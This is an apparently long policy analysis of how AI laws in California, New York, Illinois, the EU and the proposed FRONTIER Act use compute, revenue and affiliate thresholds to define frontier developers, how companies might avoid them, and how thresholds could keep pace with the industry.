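In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion. Before the purchase, Anysphere had large revenue but had built at least one of its main models on another company's model. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, its coding model Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi.

Cursor looks like a major AI company by revenue alone. It says its annualised revenue passed $500 million in June 2025 and $1 billion that November. It would have comfortably passed the $200 million receipts test if its product counted as an AI service. Its revenue for calendar year 2025 was probably near $500 million, so even meeting the revenue half of California's test might have depended on how revenue was counted.

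The training compute is harder to determine. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model went into the base, and the rest was Cursor's own training. If the base took as much as Kimi K2, about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, then Cursor added about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, for a total of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The model would then be above a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold if the law counts the total, but just below it if the law counts only the developer's own training. If Moonshot used twice that much compute on the base, both figures would be above the threshold.

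Anthropic's test covers companies that develop models "requiring more than 10<sup>25</sup> training FLOP". That wording seems to include the base model's training compute, since Composer 2 couldn't exist without the base model. On that reading, Cursor, with more than $500 million in AI revenue, might have been covered by a test that most people would expect to apply only to the big laboratories. It would still have been exempt in California, because even the larger compute estimate is only about a quarter of the state's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

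Cursor now meets the revenue test because it joined SpaceX and the whole group's sales count. Joining didn't make Cursor the developer of Grok, and a regulator would still need to know which company in the group trains each model.

### Requiring all the tests, or any one of them

Suppose a law set thresholds for three of these measures: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, $500 million in gross revenue and 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic probably meets the compute threshold. It easily meets the revenue threshold, because at its third-quarter rate it takes in $500 million in less than three days. It probably doesn't meet the user threshold, because it sells mainly to businesses.

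If the law requires a company to meet all three thresholds (compute, revenue and users), Anthropic is exempt, despite being worth more than a trillion dollars and having some of the most capable models in the world. Its weakest figure is enough to exempt it, however large the other two are. If the law requires only one of the three, Anthropic qualifies on revenue alone.

Of the fourteen companies, a law that required all three tests would cover OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, plus Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba if they have trained a large enough model. A law that required any one test would cover at least nine, those seven plus Anthropic and Nvidia, which qualify on revenue alone. Perplexity would also qualify after a full year at its current revenue rate. The any-one rule would also cover thousands of companies that aren't in the table, including the conglomerate that sells groceries,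 engines and insurance.

Combining tests also affects how much a regulator has to find out. When a law joins its tests with "and", a company that clearly fails one of them is exempt. Nobody knows how much compute Safe Superintelligence has used, but it has no revenue, so it falls below California's upper tier regardless. Adding the revenue test to the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold cuts the question marks in the table from eight to five. When the tests are joined with "or", clearly meeting one is enough for a company to be covered. Microsoft's training compute is also unknown, but its $282 billion in sales would be enough to cover it under a law that accepted either compute or revenue.

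A law can combine thresholds using both "and" and "or". Anthropic's test requires a company to meet the compute threshold and either the AI revenue or the research spending threshold. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require a company to meet the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that misses any one of them falls outside those tiers.

Moving the brackets in Anthropic's test would change which companies it covers, even if the three measures and their thresholds stayed the same. If the test were "(compute and AI revenue) or research spending", it would cover any company that spent $1 billion a year on AI research, even one that had never trained a general-purpose model. A carmaker working on self-driving software could qualify.

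### Covered in law, out of reach in practice

A law can cover a foreign company even if the regulator has no practical way to enforce it there. The three states' revenue tests count foreign sales, so a foreign company can meet them. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. A Chinese lab that trained such a model and sells American customers access to it would fit that definition. A lab that only publishes its model for anyone to download could argue that it doesn't do business in the United States, even if many Americans use the model.

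Fortune reports that at one point in July 2026, Chinese companies had made six of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter, including the top five. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can switch between models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

Revenue tests understate this influence, because Chinese models are much cheaper and many are free to download. *Leading AI companies* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. You and Bye estimated that the two American companies were earning $105 billion a year in August 2026, which would put the six Chinese firms at about $10 billion combined. A lab could have one of the most popular models in the United States and still have less than $500 million in revenue.

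Even working out whether DeepSeek is covered would be difficult. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so California would have to add the fund's revenue to DeepSeek's. Neither company has to show its accounts to an American regulator. Courts also generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, so a penalty of $1 million would be hard to collect from a lab with no American assets.

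In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its handling of personal data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the model, so anyone in Italy could still download a copy or use one that another company hosted.

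Alibaba is much easier to reach because its shares trade in New York, it rents out computing in the United States and Europe, and AliExpress has millions of European customers. In June 2025, the European Commission made a set of promises from AliExpress legally binding under the Digital Services Act. Alibaba has a European business to protect, so it has a reason to cooperate on AI as well.

The EU's compute threshold can also determine whether a foreign lab must appoint a representative in the EU for regulators to contact. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint one before offering a general-purpose model there, but exempts open models that pose no systemic risk. DeepSeek would normally need no representative for an open model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but would need one for a model above it, though the Commission may have trouble finding out whether a model exceeds the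 threshold.

American regulators can more easily reach the companies that use or host Chinese models, such as Airbnb and OpenRouter. But those companies didn't train the models, so California's law doesn't treat them as the developers. A separate rule could forbid American companies from hosting a particular model, though copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

Some of the question marks in the table would therefore be harder to resolve than others. A state attorney general could demand training records from Microsoft or Amazon and go to court if they refused, but Moonshot could ignore the demand.

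## How do companies respond to a size threshold?

Crossing a size threshold can reduce a company's profit, which gives it a reason to stop growing or to make itself look smaller. Suppose a law's duties cost $20 million a year and apply above $500 million in revenue, and a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. Just below the threshold, it makes $100 million a year. Just above, it makes $80 million after compliance costs. Its profit doesn't get back to $100 million until revenue reaches $600 million. In general:

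width of the loss zone = yearly compliance cost ÷ profit margin

A company growing by 5% a year would take almost four years to get from $500 million to $600 million in revenue, so it might well limit its growth to stay under the threshold. But a company that triples its revenue every year would cover the same range in two months. Under the three state laws, which count revenue over whole calendar years, the faster-growing company might skip that range entirely, going from $300 million one year to $900 million the next.

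Owners of AI labs usually care more about valuation than profit, so they may accept the cost of compliance even though many labs make no profit and extra sales would never pay for it. If investors value a lab at ten times its sales, turning away $10 million in sales to stay below the threshold could cost the owners $100 million, five times the yearly compliance bill.

The incentive also depends on what the law requires. Senator Sanders's bill would take half of a company's shares once its AI receipts passed $200 million. If investors valued the company at 20 times receipts, crossing the threshold would cost its owners $2 billion, and their stake wouldn't regain its earlier value until receipts reached $400 million. Even a company tripling its receipts every year would need more than seven months to grow that much.

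A company above the threshold could also ignore the law. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company that fails to file the required statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. For other violations, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Ignoring most duties under the federal FRONTIER Act would be far riskier, because the penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day.

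### Evidence from other industries

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and an unusually large number of firms have just under 50. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) compares the sizes of French firms from 1995 to 2007 with the sizes an economic model predicts without the laws. It estimates that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the whole economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

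The GDP figures don't apply to AI, because the French rule affects firms throughout the economy and the AI laws affect perhaps a dozen. But developers could still cluster just below a compute threshold, because they decide how long to train a model, much as an employer decides whether to hire a fiftieth worker. Revenue is harder to control precisely, because it depends on customers.

American audit rules are a closer parallel to the duties in AI laws. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls, but companies could delay complying if outsiders held less than $75 million of their shares. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this difference to isolate the law's effects. Companies that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance reduced the market value of small firms overall.

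Some companies deliberately stayed below $75 million. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders held, released more bad news and reported lower earnings. So companies sometimes depress their own valuation, even though doing so normally harms their owners. An AI lab worth billions has much less reason to do this, because an audit costs a far smaller share of its value.

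The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rules for banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones for those above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, found that many banks shrank to avoid the rules, leaving an unusually large number just below each threshold. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 25 of 167 banks slightly below $10 billion (15%) grew past that level before the act and stayed above it for four quarters. After the act, 16 of 217 (7%) did.

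Compliance costs probably explain only part of why banks stayed below size thresholds. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of such thresholds, cites research finding that crossing $50 billion in assets added about $4.16 million a year to a bank's compliance costs. A $50 billion bank earning 1% a year on its assets could cover that by growing less than 1%. Banks also had other reasons to stay small, such as a cap on debit card fees for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. AI companies might avoid a threshold because they fear closer supervision, even if complying costs little.

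Some banks chose to grow well past the threshold by buying other banks. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2022) found in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then used acquisitions to grow faster as they crossed it. In an earlier brief, Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew (2018) found that banks near the threshold were more likely to make an acquisition than similar banks before the act, and that they paid more and bought larger targets.

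The same could happen in AI. In the example at the start of this section, a lab with $480 million in revenue could buy another with $150 million in revenue, which would bring its total to $630 million, beyond the loss zone. A threshold meant to protect small labs could lead some of them to merge.

Raising a threshold can change what companies do even if their size stays the same. American companies must notify the government before completing mergers above a certain value, and in 2001 the minimum rose from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared newly exempt mergers with others over the same period. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The paper attributed nearly all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

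More mergers between competitors don't necessarily reduce competition, and Stapp (2019) criticised the study in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* for not showing whether they did. Later research on American dialysis clinics, described in Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, found that mergers exempt from reporting concentrated local markets and made care worse. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits for $10 million in costs.

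This finding may carry over to AI better than the others, because it doesn't depend on slow growth. A lab that doesn't have to report on its internal use of models may take risks it would otherwise avoid. But the effect would probably be weaker, because antitrust agencies can challenge a merger in court, while the state AI laws mostly require disclosure.

### Have AI companies avoided thresholds?

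Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry companies will train models just below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or restructure to avoid the $500 million revenue threshold, but it names no company that has done either. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the best-known developers are too far above the revenue threshold to get below it.

A reduction in compute isn't proof of avoidance either. OpenAI's reduction between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, for example, seems to have had a technical reason.

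Nvidia responded to a threshold for products by redesigning its chips to fall below it. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It designed the H800 in a similar way, and DeepSeek used that chip to train its V3 model. In October 2023, the government dropped the data-rate test and restricted both chips.

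One suspected case of avoidance involves merger rules. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The Wall Street Journal reported that June that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid merger review.

### Who controls a lab?

The affiliate rules in the state laws are meant to stop a large company from avoiding the revenue threshold by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. The rules depend on whether one company controls another, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the laws in New York and Illinois don't define "control".

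The California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code section 79875*, written for other purposes, defines "control" as the power to direct an entity's management and policies, or ownership of more than 50% of the votes. A court could borrow that definition for SB 53 but wouldn't have to.

**Minority investors.** The law firm Steptoe warns that affiliates could include major investors. Suppose a cloud company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30% of a lab with $80 million in revenue. Under the borrowed definition, the stake alone wouldn't make the cloud company an affiliate, but a contract letting it choose the lab's management probably would. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, but OpenAI's nonprofit foundation had the right to appoint the board, so Microsoft probably didn't control OpenAI. OpenAI has enough revenue to meet the threshold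 without counting Microsoft's.

A legislature could count part of a minority investor's revenue. The EU's definition of a small business does this for owners with stakes between 25% and 50%. Under that rule, the cloud company's 30% stake would add $60 billion to the lab's total. This would prevent disputes about control, but many startups with a rich investor would also count as large, which might discourage such investments.

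New York requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners, which could help the regulator find affiliates. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5%, while a publicly traded company only has to name owners with at least 50%, though securities filings usually disclose large stakes in publicly traded companies. The bigger problem is that a lab that considers itself below the threshold doesn't file a disclosure at all.

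Suppose two companies, each with $10 billion in revenue, set up a lab as a joint venture and own half each. If neither controls it, the lab could train a frontier model and have only the basic duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes this harder by defining a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". The regulator could argue that the two owners and the lab together are the developer. The Illinois General Assembly used the same definition, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

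The same wording could matter if related companies split the training of a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and its sister company trains it further with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total is above 10<sup>26</sup>, but neither company used that much itself. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but doesn't explicitly add their compute, so both companies could argue that they aren't frontier developers.

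**Spin-outs.** The state laws don't specify when to determine a lab's affiliates. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue sells its lab in March 2027. The lab could lose its heavier duties that month if only current affiliates count, but it would keep them until January 2028 if its 2026 affiliates count.

**Licensing.** A lab could also stay below the revenue threshold by licensing its model to a much larger company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only license, host or build on others' models aren't frontier developers. For example, the lab could receive $100 million a year for the license while the larger company sold the model to millions of people.

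An earlier version of New York's law, from the New York State Senate, partly addressed this. A company that received full intellectual property rights to a frontier model would have taken over the seller's status as its developer, but not if the seller kept any of those rights. The final law dropped this rule.

### SpaceX and xAI

How much revenue counts for xAI depends heavily on which related companies are included. *SpaceX and xAI Complete Merge*, a newsletter post by chinasuperpowers, put xAI's revenue at about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, xAI would earn about $428 million a year, which is below California's threshold.

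xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 in a $33 billion share deal (Fortune, 2026). According to the investor Tunguz, SpaceX's stock market filing gives 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion for its AI segment, which includes X, and $18.7 billion for the whole group. X's revenue was therefore probably enough to put xAI over SB 53's revenue threshold when the law took effect in January 2026, a month before SpaceX bought xAI.

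SpaceX controls xAI. Public records list SpaceX as the managing member of xAI's holding company, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*.

It is harder to tell whether Tesla is an affiliate. Fortune reports that Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before the merger, less than 1% of the $250 billion at which the merger reportedly valued xAI. That stake doesn't give Tesla control, but Tesla would still be an affiliate if Elon Musk controls both companies. A Delaware judge ruled in 2024 that Musk controlled Tesla for the purpose of setting his own pay, although he owned only about 22% of it. The state's supreme court later restored the pay package on other grounds.

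Adding Tesla wouldn't change xAI's status, but Tesla's sales of roughly $95 billion would raise the group's total about sixfold. That could matter if a regulator divided its costs among companies by revenue. Sales between companies in the group would matter too, since Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that much of the revenue of xAI's holding company came from Musk's other businesses.

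### Which measures are easiest to manipulate?

| Measure | A cheap way to reduce it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | End a training run slightly early | Larger cuts make the model worse |
| Gross revenue | Delay sales until January, or count partner sales net | Auditors check the accounts, and affiliates' sales count |
| AI revenue | Attribute more of a bundle's price to its other parts | Prices for the same AI product sold separately |
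| Development spending | Label development as something else, or contract it out | Payroll records and invoices |
| Valuation | Change the terms on which a private company sells shares | A listed company's owners lose money if its price falls |
| Monthly active users | Choose a narrower definition of an active user | A definition in the law |

AI revenue and development spending are the easiest measures to change on paper, because both depend on how a company divides shared income or costs between AI and its other business. Gross revenue is harder to manipulate because it doesn't require this division.

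Training compute is the easiest measure for a company to actually reduce, at least near the threshold. A developer that had planned a run of 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could stop at 0.99 × 10<sup>26</sup>, using about 6% less compute and saving roughly $8 million at the rental price assumed earlier. The model would probably be almost as capable. A developer that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to compete can't do this.

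### Making avoidance less worthwhile

Tiers reduce the cost of crossing any one threshold. If a law spread its $20 million in duties equally over four thresholds, crossing each would cost $5 million, and each loss zone would be $25 million wide instead of $100 million. American bank regulators did something similar in 2019, when they replaced a single category above $50 billion with four, adding fewer new rules at each step, as Siedlarek and Wang explain in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*. A cash levy can avoid the jump in cost entirely by applying only to revenue above the threshold.

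A phase-in period gives a growing company time to get through the loss zone before it has to comply. Illinois's audit rule and the FRONTIER Act's framework rule both allow 90 days. In that time, a company that triples its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to about $655 million, which is past the loss zone in the earlier example, but a slow-growing company would still be in it.

Multi-year totals make it less useful to delay sales or spending. Moving a $30 million sale from December to January removes it from one calendar year's total, but it would be missing from the FRONTIER Act's running 36-month total for only a month. A law should add the years together rather than require a company to pass the threshold in each one. The turnover test in the EU's Digital Markets Act requires a company to pass in each year, so a single low year is enough for a company not to meet it.

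Anti-avoidance clauses target arrangements whose only real purpose is to escape a rule. The Digital Markets Act forbids companies from splitting their services to get around its thresholds. SB 53 has no such clause, only a general instruction to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. California could add a clause that disregards any arrangement whose main purpose is to keep a developer below a threshold. It could also require affiliates to add their compute together.

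Such a clause would work best against spin-outs and sham licensing deals, though a regulator might struggle to prove their purpose, since companies have many ordinary reasons to restructure. The clause should not cover a developer that trains a smaller, less capable model to avoid the duties, because the safety case for regulating that model is weaker.

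## How can a threshold keep up with a growing industry?

A threshold can go out of date even if no company tries to avoid it. As training runs, sales and prices grow, a fixed number covers more companies each year. A fixed compute threshold can also miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

### How many models will cross the compute thresholds?

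*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed each threshold. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
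| Above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

They started with the total computing used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold yearly growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 and another forecaster's estimate of 3.4-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They assumed that 40% of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied inputs to produce the ranges.

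The results depend heavily on how developers split computing between training and other uses. If they used 90% for training in 2025 and 70% from 2026 on, the 2028 medians would rise from 165 and 81 to 221 and 105. Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020 to 2023, and the true counts fell within its 90% ranges. This is a weak test because they had chosen the inputs partly using data from the same years.

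Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is the closest thing to an actual count. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 were also above it, so the forecast of 45 by the end of that year looks about right. The 10<sup>26</sup> forecast is harder to check because developers have published little about their newer models, though by Epoch AI's figures at least three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) are above that threshold. The median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models, which would require about five from each of the five companies that have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup>.

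A shortage of chips may have kept the number down. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2025 would have taken at least 200,000 chips for months. OpenAI had about 500,000, which it also needed for customers and experiments. New data centres are easing the shortage. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At that rate, a model trained there could pass the EU's threshold in about 15 hours.

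The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models, because the same developers release most of the models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from twelve developers. Under a fixed compute threshold, a regulator's workload therefore grows faster if it must assess every model than if it mainly reviews each company's safety framework.

### What growth and inflation do to $500 million

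Inflation erodes a revenue threshold slowly. If prices rise by 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will buy what about $372 million buys today. Industry growth has a much larger effect. Epoch AI noted in May 2025 that AI revenue had recently been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a lab with $20 million in annual revenue would pass $500 million within three years.

The $500 million threshold has also shrunk relative to the leading companies. It equalled nearly 4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $13 billion in August 2025, and about 1% of its annualised revenue of almost $50 billion in September 2026. To keep pace with revenue that triples every year, the threshold would have to rise to $4.5 billion in two years. Adjusting it for 3% annual inflation would raise it to only $530 million.

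Whether the threshold should follow the industry depends on its purpose. If it is meant to spare companies that can't afford to write a safety framework, adjusting it for inflation is enough, because a company with $500 million in sales can afford one no matter how much OpenAI earns. If it is meant to pick out the few largest companies, it needs to rise as they grow.

### Who can change the number?

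| Law or bill | Who decides | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Yearly advice, due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down | Whenever necessary |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | Up only | A review at least every two years |

An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing that power among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. The Department of Technology will instead recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)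 warns that this doesn't guarantee the thresholds will keep pace. Even if the legislature accepted a recommendation made in January 2027, an ordinary bill would normally take effect in January 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year.

The European Commission can amend the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to do this when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

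The Commission has not changed the threshold so far, and it was still 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the official text of 27 July 2026. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Outside experts also recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a study for the Commission's research service (Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*). They thought the existing threshold covered too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming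 test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' text would require the department to review them at least every two years and publish its reasons for raising them or keeping them unchanged. An increase could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final regulation. If the leading developers' training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow up to 25-fold between reviews and more than double again during those 180 days.

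### Why a compute threshold may need to fall

The bill directs Commerce to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These instructions can conflict with the rule that thresholds may only go up, because more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2028, and the cost of training, at the rental price assumed earlier, will have fallen from $139 million to about $15 million. If it falls sixtyfold a year, training will cost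 about $2.3 million in 2027.

The FRONTIER Act would not cover these cheaper models even if Commerce left the threshold unchanged, and raising it would widen the gap. If Commerce raised it to 10<sup>27</sup> to follow the leading developers, the dangerous model of 2028 would be about ninety times too small to be covered. On a literal reading of the act, Commerce couldn't reverse a mistaken increase, so only Congress could restore the old threshold.

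Using more compute when a model runs adds to the problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this might reduce the training compute needed for a given ability from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Erben and colleagues call lowering a threshold a last resort, because a lower number would also cover many older models that used the same compute less efficiently and are less capable. They suggest that a law might then have to exclude models developed before a certain date. There are also reasons to raise a threshold. An ability can become less dangerous as society improves its defences, and a regulator can assess only so many models. *The Closing Window* points out that no threshold will work if developers can eventually train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

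A one-way rule protects small developers from officials who want to extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. But Congress could give them much of that protection while letting Commerce lower the compute threshold, for example by requiring longer notice for decreases than for increases. There is less need to lower the revenue threshold, since inflation normally reduces its real value.

### A threshold relative to the leader

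A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this test from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. For comparison, their medians imply that about 34 new models would pass the fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in 2028 alone. Epoch AI uses another relative definition in its database, where a model is frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

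A stable number of covered models would make a regulator's workload easier to plan, but a developer could no longer tell from its own records whether the law covered it. If the largest model used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a model trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be covered. If another company then trained a model with 10<sup>27</sup>, the threshold would double to 10<sup>26</sup>, and the smaller model would become exempt without being any safer.

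Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold at the start of each quarter, based on the largest model at that time. Developers would then know the rule for the quarter, provided the regulator knew how much compute that model's developer had used. Outside estimates are too rough for this, since even those that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be three times too high or too low. The regulator would therefore need the developer's own figure, and Erben and colleagues warn that leading labs might choose what to disclose, and when, to move the threshold.

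A relative threshold also doesn't solve the problem that a particular dangerous ability takes less compute to achieve over time, because the threshold rises with the largest training run.

### Capability tests and designation

Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Congress should replace fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, would write the definition with industry and update it regularly. The definition would cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek's R1 if it had a dangerous capability, and exempt a large model that had none.

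A capability test must still either stay fixed or move with the industry. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. A fixed standard, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a particular pathogen, would keep covering models with that ability however cheap they became. A fixed standard suits a safety rule better, but it could end up covering a very large number of models.

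The law must also specify how to run the test. A model might solve 40% of a set of hacking problems with one attempt at each and 70% with a hundred, so a pass mark of 50% works only if every developer uses the same number of attempts. A developer also can't test a model before training it, so a law that requires precautions during training would still need another measure.

In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The factors it considers include the user criteria in Annex XIII. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The argument depends on treating ESM3 as a general-purpose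 model, which is debatable because it works only with proteins.

A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must give new, detailed and objective reasons, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk. Designation can therefore correct the compute threshold, one model at a time, in the direction that the FRONTIER Act doesn't allow.

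### Turnover as a first filter in the UK

The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 uses a size threshold only to limit which companies the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may designate. A company is eligible if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Before designating a company, the CMA must investigate whether it has substantial and entrenched market power in a particular digital activity, and a position of strategic significance. An investigation normally takes up to nine months, and a designation lasts five years.

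The CMA designated Google in October 2025 for its general search services. The decision included the AI-written answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. A turnover threshold alone could not have separated the two, because the same company offers both.

With this design, an outdated number does less harm. The £25 billion filter is about $33 billion (at $1.33 to the pound), and Anthropic's sales in the 12 months to November 2026 were probably about $37 billion. Passing the filter wouldn't give Anthropic any new duties. The CMA would first have to show that Anthropic's power was entrenched, which would be difficult while several competitors sell similar models. But a filter that is too high still exempts companies automatically. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could not meet either turnover test, however important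 its research became.

### Scoring companies as regulators score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, combines several measures into one score to identify banks whose failure would seriously damage the world's financial system. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, connections to other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. In each category, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for a large group of banks, and the score is the average of these shares. A bank that scores 1.3% or more must hold extra capital, and the requirement increases in steps with the score.

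The score is based on shares, so growth and inflation that affect all banks equally don't change it. The cutoff can stay at 1.3% even if every bank doubles in size.

A score for AI companies could give each of five measures a 20% weight. The figures below are invented shares of industry totals.

| Company | Compute used for research and training | AI revenue | Development spending | Users | Business customers | Score |
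|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer lab | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% | 15% | 27% |
| Business lab | 20% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 39% | 22% |
| Lab with no sales | 4% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |

The business lab scores well despite having few users. At a 2% cutoff, the lab with no sales would be exempt. If compute and development spending each counted for 30%, and the other three measures split the remaining 40% equally, that lab's score would rise to 2.7% and it would be covered. The two large labs would be covered either way, so the weights matter mainly for companies near the cutoff.

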